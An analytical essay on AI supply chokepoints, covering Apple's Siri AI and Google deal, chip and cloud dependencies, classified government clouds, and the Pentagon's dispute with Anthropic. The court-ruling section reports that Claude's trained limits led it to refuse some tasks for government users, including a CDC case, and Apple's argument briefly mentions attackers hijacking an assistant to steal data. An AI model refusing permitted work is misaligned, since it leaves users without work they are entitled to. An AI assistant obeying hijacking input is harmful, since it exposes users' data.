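Apple said in January 2026 that people were using more than 2.5 billion of its devices. Apple designs the main chips in these devices, and TSMC manufactures them. The chips run trained models well, but Apple trains its newest models on Google's TPUs. It has also not joined the race to build data centres. Apple spent about $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment in all of fiscal 2025, roughly 25% of what Alphabet spent in the third quarter of 2026.

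Apple saves on servers by running models on its customers' devices. This is difficult because a device normally has to hold an entire model in its fast working memory. Apple instead keeps a model of 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in flash storage, where a phone also keeps photos. For each request, the device loads only the most useful 1 to 4 billion parameters. If each parameter took up half a byte, the whole model would need 10 gigabytes of working memory, but the active part would need only 0.5 to 2. The customer has already paid for the chip and the memory, so each answer costs Apple almost nothing. But memory is getting more expensive, and Tsai notes that Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, has called the price increases "unprecedented".

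Apple's control of the operating system may matter more than its chips. An iPhone app can normally see only its own data and whatever else the user allows. Apple (2026) says its new assistant, Siri AI, can search a user's messages, emails and photos, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps. ChatGPT can answer questions on an iPhone but can't do most of this. In most countries, the App Store is the only ordinary way to install an iPhone app, and Apple takes up to 30% of many digital purchases.

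The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to open some of these functions to competitors. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to release Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. The European Commission rejected this plan, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), and Apple kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that each side holds the other responsible.

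Apple argues that attackers could hijack an assistant with this much access and steal passwords or photos. The danger is real, but Apple also gains if only Siri has the access. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds the argument unconvincing because Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on the Mac, where outside programs already have much more freedom. Later, in October, Apple announced extra controls on programs that can read a Mac's whole disk, citing AI agents as the reason, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026).

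### From Apple's own models to Google's help

In June 2024 Apple promised a version of Siri that could draw on personal information and act inside apps, but in March 2025 it postponed the release. In the meantime, Siri could pass difficult questions to ChatGPT. Apple (2025) described two new models of its own, one with about 3 billion parameters for devices and a larger one for servers. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple's server model had about 150 billion parameters, while the Gemini model that Apple planned to use had 1.2 trillion.

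Apple also tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before it chose Google. In a joint statement on January 12, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). They did not publish a price, but TechBriefly (2026) cites earlier estimates of around $1 billion, which Bloomberg had reported as an annual sum. TechBriefly also cites a source who said the deal was not exclusive. Fortune (2026) wrote that many people saw the agreement as an admission that Apple was struggling to develop its own models.

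MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* explains that Apple trained the server models it released in 2026 with its own data and then refined them with data from Google's frontier models. AppleInsider calls this distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, usually larger one. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple uses none of the Gemini models Google offers its customers and does not draw on Google Search for knowledge (Tsai, 2026, *Apple Foundation Models in appleOS 27*).

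There are five models in the new family:

| Model | Main use | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Everyday tasks | Apple devices |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Expressive voices and dictation | Newer, more powerful Apple devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Most server requests | Apple's chips in its own data centres |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Making and editing images | Apple's chips in its own data centres |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and multi-step tasks | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres |

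Apple had its own staff compare answers from the new models and their 2025 predecessors. The staff preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answer on 64.7% of text prompts and the older model's on 8.7%. Overall satisfaction was about 36% higher with AFM 3 Cloud, and the Pro model added about another 10%. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from a model that Apple can run in its own data centres, although Google helped to build it.

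These tests don't compare Apple's models with Gemini, Claude or GPT, so they can't show whether Apple has caught up. An average over all prompts may also understate the value of the Pro model, because people will notice its absence most on long, difficult tasks, the kind an agent has to do.

### Who can read a request to Siri

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone. Before a device sends any data, the server must prove cryptographically that it is running software Apple has approved. The server uses the data only for that request and keeps no copy. Apple's engineers have no special access to a running server, and outside researchers can inspect the published software.

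In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Google owns the machines, but Apple controls the software that handles requests. For parts that could leak data if tampered with, chips from at least two independent vendors must confirm that the software is genuine. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the system. It was still phasing in some of these protections during the summer test period. In July it added a notice for features that send data to Google's servers (Christoffel 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*).

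If the system works as designed, neither Apple nor Google can read what a user asks Siri. Google can't use the questions to improve Gemini either, so it gets much less from Siri than from its own app. Only the contract, not the encryption, obliges Google to keep supplying the service, and Apple would have to move the Pro model elsewhere if the contract ended.

### How Siri AI has fared

Apple released Siri AI as a beta, starting with English, and added more languages on October 26, 2026. On phones, it needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. It was not available in China at launch because Apple had not yet met regulatory requirements there. The total of 2.5 billion Apple devices therefore greatly overstates its reach. In January, Apple's finance chief declined to say what share of customers had a phone powerful enough for the new Siri, according to Fortune.

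In an early review, *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, Bhutani (2026) found a test version of the new Siri imperfect but much better than the old one. Two days with a test version can't show whether people will keep using it.

Apple's sales figures are better evidence of what it needs. Apple made a profit of $42.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (MacRumors, *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results*, 2026), months before it had a competitive assistant to sell. Most buyers evidently did not choose a phone for its AI. In a poll attached to Bhutani's article, 64% said they would not change platforms for better AI features. Only 72 people voted, on a website about Android, but the result is consistent with Apple's sales.

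That could change as assistants become agents like Meta's Muse. Apple is developing an agent, but Chawake (2026) argues in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* that the company's slow release cycle could leave it behind.

### Two payments in opposite directions

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, the browser on every iPhone. According to evidence in the US government's case against Google, the payment was $20 billion in 2022, and Apple received 36% of the advertising revenue from searches in Safari. These figures imply that those searches brought Google about $56 billion that year.

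If Google lost the default and stopped paying, it would save $20 billion but lose the revenue from everyone who didn't switch back. It would be worse off if it lost more than 36% of the revenue the default brings in. In 2020 Google estimated that it would lose 60 to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads, so the payment was probably a good deal for Google. The court that barred exclusive deals in 2025 still allows Google to pay for the default.

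If Apple pays Google $1 billion a year for the model technology, Google pays Apple around 20 times that amount. This suggests that access to Apple's users is scarcer than a good model, which is probably right, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much scarcer.

One reason is that Google pays Apple a share of the money that Safari searches earn, while a Siri answer brings in no advertising revenue for Apple to share. The search payment may also reward Apple for not starting its own search engine.

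A model's price also depends on how good the next-best one is. Suppose, using invented figures, that Google's model is worth $10 billion a year to Apple, a competitor's is worth $9.5 billion, and either would cost its developer $0.5 billion to supply. The competitor could offer its model at cost, leaving Apple $9 billion better off, so Google can't charge more than $1 billion. If the competitor's model were worth only $4 billion, Google could charge up to $6.5 billion. The price in the first case is low because Apple has a good alternative, even though it would lose a great deal without any model.

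Google may also have accepted a lower fee from Apple than another lab would. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman said in January 2026 that Anthropic had wanted several billion dollars a year. Anthropic needs income from its models, while Google could also benefit from keeping a competitor out of Siri and staying on good terms with Apple, which sends it many of its searches.

The two figures also differ in quality. The search payment figure comes from court evidence about 2022, while the model fee figure comes from press reports about a later contract. It is unclear whether the $1 billion fee includes training on TPUs or the use of Google's data centres.

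### A replaceable supplier or a dependence on a rival

The case that models are replaceable inputs is fairly strong. Apple considered three suppliers, and its agreement with Google reportedly leaves it free to use others. Apple wrote the software that connects Siri to personal data and apps, and four of the five models run on Apple's own chips. A user who likes Siri AI has no particular reason to think of Google. Google doesn't get to show iPhone users its brand or collect their conversations, although Campus Technology's *Apple and Google Strike AI Deal to Bring Gemini Models to Siri* (2026) calls the agreement a distribution win for Google.

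Apple turned to Google after its own models fell behind, even though Google's Android competes with the iPhone. Apple now relies on Google for training chips, data from frontier models and the machines that run its most capable model. If Google ended the relationship, Apple could probably keep using the models on its devices, though the licence terms are secret. Developing better ones would be harder. Google could also put its best features on Android first without breaking any published term. PPC Land reports that Elon Musk objected to the agreement within hours because it added to the power Google already had through Android and Chrome. Musk sells a competing model, but his concern is reasonable.

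On present evidence, Apple needs access to a leading model but does not need to own one. That depends on several labs' models staying close in quality. If one lab moved far ahead, it could charge Apple much more or refuse to supply it.

A change of supplier would be the clearest test of whether Apple depends on Google. If Siri stayed just as good after Apple moved to Anthropic or trained its next models alone, that would show Google's technology was replaceable. If Apple instead renewed the contract at several times the price, that would suggest it depends on Google.

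Another useful measure would be how often people with Siri AI on their iPhones still open ChatGPT or Gemini. If they usually do, a better model matters more to them than Apple's button and permissions. Safari may already be losing searches to AI. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified in May 2025 that searches in the browser had fallen for the first time in April, and he blamed AI. Google replied that total searches from Apple devices were still growing.

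Agents that bypass apps would be a bigger threat to Apple. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents. An agent that runs on a company's own servers can read a user's email through an online account or buy a subscription on a website without needing permission to control other apps on the iPhone, and Apple may earn no commission on the sale. Apple could still restrict access to messages and photos stored on the phone. But if agents can do most of what people want without that data, customers will find it easier to replace the iPhone, and Apple will have more reason to want its own leading model.

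## Whether one decisive chokepoint remains when a company owns several layers

Apple's decisive chokepoint is probably chip manufacturing. The company could keep selling iPhones without Google's help with AI, but without TSMC it would soon have no new ones to sell. The chokepoint is harder to identify for a company like Alphabet, which owns most of the layers people usually propose as decisive.

### The power to stop and the power to act alone

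A chokepoint gives its owner the power to stop others. ASML could stop anyone from equipping a new leading-edge chip factory by refusing to sell its lithography machines, but it can't change a chatbot's answers or decide who may use one.

Owning many layers lets a company act without others' consent. Alphabet can change what Gemini tells a billion people without asking any other company, although it can't stop OpenAI from training a rival model. To measure this independence, one has to list the outsiders whose agreement the company still needs. Its power to stop others depends on who its customers are and what alternatives they have.

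The online essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* distinguishes control over what AI systems do from concentration among the companies that develop AI or provide it as a service. Development can be concentrated even when provision is not, for example if a few developers license their models to many independent hosts. A chokepoint in chips mainly affects who can develop and provide AI, while a company's power to act alone mainly affects what the systems do. When xAI changed Grok's instructions, for instance, Grok's answers on X changed within a day.

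In a paper on human rights in the European Union, Marciniak argues that private decisions of this kind are most dangerous when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. By this standard, a large company that users can easily leave may be less of a problem than a smaller one that is hard to leave.

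### Whether the question dissolves, moves upstream or survives

When one company is strong at every possible chokepoint, perhaps no single one is decisive. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four possible chokepoints: computing resources, data, access to models and product distribution. Google has a lot of all four. If a regulator made it treat rival assistants equally on Android, it could still make their developers wait longest for its TPU chips. A rule that opens one layer to rivals may therefore achieve little if the company can disadvantage them in another.

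But a company that owns part of every layer does not necessarily control any of them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* gives the example of the American car industry in the mid-twentieth century, when a few vertically integrated manufacturers competed with one another. Other companies owned about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so Google's holdings give it great freedom to act but much less power to stop others from acting.

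Others would say that the chokepoint has moved upstream, to the outside suppliers that even full-stack companies depend on. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by their position in supply relationships and found TSMC furthest upstream. Apple was among the furthest downstream in the supply of models, with a position close to the US military's. The ranking covers only publicly reported ties, but TSMC's place in it is unsurprising.

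Akimitsu adds that competition authorities can do little about these upstream layers. They can block a merger between two cloud companies, but they can't create a second maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines or order a foreign government to share its refineries. States try to influence these layers with export controls and subsidies, so a government, rather than the supplier, may decide whether to refuse a customer.

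Upstream suppliers depend on others too. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) notes that ASML relies on specialised makers of optics and lasers, and that Taiwan's chip factories need foreign equipment, software and customers. TSMC could do enormous damage to Google, but it would lose a major customer and gain no control over Gemini.

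Even TSMC's dominance of advanced packaging may not last. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, writes that TSMC's main packaging lines are sold out through 2027 and that Intel is the only credible alternative. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*, reports that Google chose Intel's method for its next generation of TPUs. If these plans work, Google will have found a second supplier within about two years.

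Replacing TSMC as the maker of the processor itself is harder. According to TechNews' *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (2026), Google was also in talks with Samsung about making components for a new TPU, but TSMC would continue to make the logic core, which does the calculations.

Electricity is a different kind of limit. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) describes power as the emerging bottleneck as Google links TPUs across several data centres. Akimitsu reports that planned American power plants with about 2,600 gigawatts of capacity are waiting for a grid connection, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. This queue also slows Google's competitors, and no one in it has chosen to block Google.

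A government can turn the queue for grid connections into a chokepoint. Marciniak recounts that in 2026 Denmark's government proposed replacing first-come, first-served connections with an order based on social priorities. Hospitals, defence and households that want heat pumps could then go ahead of large data centres. This would give Denmark the power to refuse connections to data centres on its own territory, but a company could build elsewhere.

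The best reason to keep looking for one decisive chokepoint is that some layers take much longer to replace than others. Marciniak argues that a supplier's power depends on its market share and also on the cost of switching, the time customers need to test and approve a new supplier, their inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity. Adding a second chip designer does little to reduce customers' dependence if both use the same factory.

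The damage from a supplier's refusal to sell depends on how much longer it takes to replace the supplier than to use up existing stocks. A manufacturer that needs 12 months to approve a new supplier but has only three months of stock must stop production for nine months. With 12 months of stock, it would not have to stop. Chinese companies protected themselves this way by stockpiling foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect.

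Gallium shows why a concentration score is a poor substitute for this calculation. China produces about 99% of it, but Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing aluminium and zinc processing streams could yield five times current production. This would require extra recovery equipment but no new mines. Private companies have hesitated because cheaper Chinese gallium could ruin them, as it did producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan. A government could probably end this chokepoint within several years by guaranteeing companies a price, but it could not get a second supplier comparable to ASML that quickly.

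### What would happen if a supplier refused tomorrow

One can test each layer by asking who would have to stop if its supplier refused to serve them tomorrow, how soon they would stop, and what substitutes exist. The table applies this test to Google, Apple and the specialised lab Anthropic. The timings are rough judgements and ignore contracts that would make some refusals unlawful.

| What a supplier withholds | Google | Anthropic | Apple |
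|---|---|---|---|
| New ASML machines, from all chipmakers | No immediate effect; chip supply grows more slowly after a year or more; no substitute | The same, through its suppliers | The same |
| TSMC's chips | Services continue; new TPUs stop within months; Samsung or Intel could take over after years | Services continue; new capacity from affected suppliers stops arriving | Sales of new devices stop within months; the same slow substitutes |
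| High-bandwidth memory from one of the three makers | Fewer new TPUs within months; the other two makers have little to spare | Slower growth | Little direct effect, because phones use other kinds of memory |
| Grid power at one large site | The site stops when backup power runs out; some work moves elsewhere | The same, through its suppliers | Models on users' devices continue |
| Cloud capacity from the largest outside supplier | Little effect, because Google owns most of its capacity | Much of the service could stop at once; other clouds have limited room | Siri's hardest requests fail at once; simpler ones continue |
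| Another company's frontier model | No effect on Gemini | No effect on Claude | Current models probably continue; another lab could help with later ones |
| Access to phones through another company's app store | Loses new iPhone users at once; Android continues | Loses new app users at once; the website and business sales continue | No effect, because Apple owns the store |

Losing TSMC would hurt Google gradually. Suppose Google got no new chips while everyone else's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales. Google's share of total capacity would fall from 25% to about 12% after one year and 5% after two. It could still serve its users, but it would struggle to train the largest new models.

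Anthropic is much more exposed to a provider suddenly refusing to supply computing because it rents most of what it uses. Marciniak observes that cloud access can become a bottleneck no matter who owns the chips.

Losing TSMC would hurt Apple much sooner than Google, because nearly every device Apple sells needs a new chip, while Google earns money for years from chips it has already installed. TSMC is still the most dangerous supplier for either company to lose, while for Anthropic it is a cloud company.

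The model developer Anthropic refused terms set by the Pentagon, its customer. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and his department began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified work.

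Generals were already calling small defence AI companies by April (Stone, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, 2026). In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The change therefore took around six months or more. As a further consequence of refusing, Anthropic remained shut out of military contracts after an appeals court ruling (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

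This case suggests that one model developer cannot stop a wealthy customer for long when others have comparable models. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a sudden cut-off, because the Pentagon had months to prepare. Testing the other models also does not establish that their developers accepted the uses Anthropic had refused.

### How many companies have to agree

The number of separate companies might matter because each one could block a project. Suppose a government orders a harmful AI surveillance system that needs a chip supplier, a cloud company, a model developer and a distributor. None of the four can be replaced, and each independently refuses with probability 0.3, an invented figure. The project goes ahead only if all four agree, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

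If one company owns all four layers and makes a single decision, the probability that no one refuses is 0.70. If it also needs an outside supplier that is equally likely to agree and decides independently, the probability falls to 0.7², or 0.49.

The assumptions are easy to dispute, starting with the assumption that the four companies decide independently. They may all fear the same government, need the same investors or share a supplier. Marciniak notes in a human rights paper that seemingly separate models can depend on one cloud or chip company. If the four companies make the same decision half the time and decide independently otherwise, the probability rises from 0.24 to 0.47. Punishing one company for refusing could raise it further by discouraging the others from refusing.

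Suppliers also rarely know what customers do with their products. TSMC may make a chip years before anyone plans the project that uses it. If each of the four companies has a one-in-three chance of learning the purpose, its chance of refusing falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The project then proceeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, almost the same probability as inside one company whose management knows the purpose.

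Substitute suppliers also weaken the check, so the competition that usually protects customers also protects a customer with a harmful project. If the government can turn to a second supplier in each layer, it loses access to a layer only when both refuse, which has a probability of 0.09. The project then proceeds with probability 0.91⁴, or about 0.69. A fair comparison would also let the government turn to a second integrated company, in which case the project proceeds with probability 0.91.

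Employees inside a company can refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew its contract. If engineers whose work is essential refuse independently with probability 0.3, the chance that no one refuses falls from 0.70 to 0.49 for the integrated company. But managers can reassign or replace employees more easily than they can replace TSMC. Separate companies also have employees who can refuse, so separation still has an advantage.

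The figure for the integrated company may also be too low, because if its leaders want the project, they have no reason to refuse it. The leaders of a separate company would have to persuade three other companies.

| Assumption | Four separate companies | Integrated ownership |
|---|---|---|
| All decide independently | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| The four make the same decision half the time | 0.47 | 0.70 |
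| Each separate company has a one-in-three chance of knowing the purpose | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| The client has a second choice in each layer, or a second integrated company | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Essential engineers can also refuse | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| One company's leaders want the project themselves | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Separate ownership lowers the probability in every row, but sometimes only slightly. It helps most when suppliers know what a project is for, decide independently and are hard to replace. Under the same conditions, one supplier could also block a useful project or demand a high price for its consent.

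### The version still worth asking

Chokepoints are easier to assess for a particular company than for AI as a whole, because withholding a needed input would stop Google, Anthropic and Apple at different points or at different speeds. The useful questions are who could stop the company, how soon, and how long it would need to find a replacement. The answers would also help a government decide where a stockpile or a second supplier is worth the cost.

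Once Google has the chips, the data centres and the model, it may not need any other company's consent to use them for a harmful project. TSMC could make it harder for Google to build a more powerful system in two years' time, but it could not stop Google from misusing one that is already running. Only Google's own staff, its users or a government could do that.

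## Cloud companies that run classified and core government systems

Governments can restrain companies like Google, but they also buy computing from them. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run data centres that hold classified American military and intelligence data. Officials may hesitate to regulate companies they depend on this heavily, and the companies may be reluctant to refuse government requests because they want the contracts.

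### How a classified cloud works

An ordinary cloud region is a group of data centres that many customers share and that the provider's engineers manage remotely. For sensitive but unclassified government work, the provider sets aside machines, restricts who may work on them and accepts more inspections. For secret work, it builds another copy of its cloud with no connection to the public internet, known as an air gap. Agencies reach this copy through their own classified networks.

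The air gap slows maintenance. Engineers write software updates outside the gap, and after security checks, staff carry them in on approved storage devices or send them through equipment that passes data in only one direction. Staff bring in AI models the same way, as files. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an air-gapped cloud for American intelligence agencies.

Each region needs official approval for the kind of data it holds. FedRAMP, the general federal scheme, has low, moderate and high levels. The Pentagon adds Impact Levels: 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and 6 covers data classified as secret. Top secret systems need a separate approval. Because vetting can take a long time, a newcomer can't quickly replace an approved supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that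 Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support top secret projects.

The agency and the cloud provider share administrative control. The agency's administrators decide which employees can open which files and can hold the encryption keys. The provider's operators run the hardware and the software that divides it among users. In a classified region, these operators need security clearances.

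| | Government region with an internet connection | Air-gapped classified region |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider can see | Bills and usage; stored data only if it has the keys, though operators might reach data during processing | The same, but only through cleared staff inside |
| What it can switch off | Accounts or whole services, remotely | Nothing remotely; cleared staff would have to act, or the company could withhold updates and spare parts |

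These protections depend on the people who apply them. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems holding sensitive unclassified data. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work after the report.

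Once a model is deployed, its developer has less access than the cloud operator. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, alter a deployed model or shut it down. To change how Claude behaved, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before use.

### The main American contracts

| Contract | Holders | Ceiling | Status |
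|---|---|---|---|
| C2S, for the intelligence agencies (2013) | Amazon | $600 million | Succeeded by C2E |
| C2E, for the intelligence agencies (2020) | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Reportedly tens of billions of dollars over 15 years | Holders compete for individual orders |
| WildandStormy, for the National Security Agency | Amazon | Up to $10 billion | The agency confirmed the award in 2022 after a protest by Microsoft |
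| Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, or JWCC, for the Pentagon (2022) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion, shared | Runs to June 2028; officials have been planning a successor, JWCC Next |
| GenAI.mil, for the Pentagon (2025) | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX | No single ceiling | Three models in use since August 2026 |

A contract's ceiling is the most an agency may order under it, and actual spending can be far lower. The companies holding JWCC contracts have to win each order separately, and by August 2024 the Pentagon had placed only about $1 billion in orders.

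JWCC replaced JEDI, a ten-year cloud contract worth up to $10 billion that the Pentagon awarded to Microsoft alone in 2019. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to its founder had influenced the choice, and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 before it had delivered much. Dividing the work among four companies made it harder for one losing bidder to delay the whole program, and let the Pentagon switch suppliers from one order to the next.

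GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff use commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing.

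About 3 million military and civilian workers can use GenAI.mil (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). It had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Google had thus reached more than half of the department's workforce before either rival arrived, though the figure doesn't show how often people used the service.

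All three models are approved up to Impact Level 5, so staff may not give them classified material. ChatGPT's version is for paperwork in areas such as planning and logistics. For classified work, the Pentagon had relied on a special version of Claude, which it accessed through other companies' platforms.

### SpaceX's rockets and satellites

SpaceX supplies Grok to the Pentagon under the name Starshield AI, but the government depends far more on the company's rockets and satellites. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned 28 of 54 planned national security launches to SpaceX, for $5.9 billion. United Launch Alliance received 19 and Blue Origin seven. SpaceX also has a $1.8 billion contract to build spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, according to Reuters. The armed forces use its Starlink network for communications.

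A satellite operator can cut off a customer more easily than the operator of an air-gapped cloud can. Reuters reported that Elon Musk ordered engineers to switch off Starlink in parts of Ukraine, including areas near Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that Ukrainian troops lost communications. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

In June 2025 Musk and President Trump quarrelled in public. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk said he would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA needed to take astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and Trump did not cancel the contracts. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

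### Israel's contracts

In 2021, Israel chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a government cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the contract bars both companies from suspending service or restricting how Israel uses it, even if that use breaks their standard terms of service.

Microsoft, which had lost the Nimbus competition, sold cloud services to the Israeli military under other agreements. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft investigated and switched off some of the services the unit used. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records for the investigation and had not looked at the customer's data.

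This shows that a provider can enforce its terms against a state's intelligence service, at least in an ordinary connected region. Microsoft acted only after journalists told it what the data was, and its other work for the Israeli military continued. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

### What each side would lose

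When a government leaves a cloud provider, engineers have to copy its files and rewrite the parts of its software that rely on that provider's databases and security tools. Officials then have to approve the new system. Suppose an agency pays $100 million a year for a cloud and moving would cost $150 million. The provider can charge up to $30 million a year more than a rival before the agency would save money over five years by moving.

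Microsoft's recent history suggests that these costs are high. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into government email accounts on Microsoft's cloud, including the commerce secretary's. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate, but the government continued to buy from it.

Having four companies on JWCC, the Pentagon's cloud contract, helps most with new projects. An agency can put its next system on Oracle's cloud, but that does not make it cheaper to move an old one off Amazon's. AI models are easier to replace than cloud providers. A Pentagon memorandum of March 5, 2026 gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which would be very little time to move a large classified system to another cloud.

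The revenue at stake is small for the largest companies. If the Pentagon spent JWCC's whole ceiling, split equally among the four contract holders and spread evenly over the life of the contract, each would get about $410 million a year, or 0.2% of Amazon's annualised cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The government can also hurt these companies by withholding clearances, refusing export licences, bringing competition cases or discouraging other customers from dealing with them. Cen and colleagues list supporting, regulating and procuring AI among the roles of public bodies. An official unhappy with a supplier in a contract negotiation may therefore be able to call on colleagues with power over the rest of the supplier's business.

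### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute over Claude tested these powers, and two court rulings describe much of it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's terms for military customers had always included these two bans, and the Pentagon had granted the company its clearance with them in place. The Pentagon's position hardened on January 9, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI services contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

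Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept or be excluded as a supply chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply things it needs for national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they treated Claude as both dangerous and essential.

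Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies from the Treasury to the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within days. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal exclusion letter, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

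Anthropic challenged the exclusion in both California and Washington because the Pentagon had used two statutes. The statute at issue in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Only the federal appeals court in Washington may review the Pentagon's use of the other, which refers to "any person", including anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation.

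On August 27 the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a fair hearing. It also held that the law gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. The judge said the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the second statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court gave weight to the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing some tasks for government users. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting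 a contract term, not for its opinions.

The two courts were partly answering different questions. The California court's finding that Anthropic has no remote control over Claude is convincing, since the government offered no evidence against it. But even without remote control, a model's training can lead it to refuse a lawful order, which was the appeals court's concern. There is little evidence about such refusals. The best-documented case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew.

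A supplier that openly states its limits does not obviously resemble a saboteur. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

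The case for the Pentagon is that a commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not by itself justify telling contractors to stop all business with the company.

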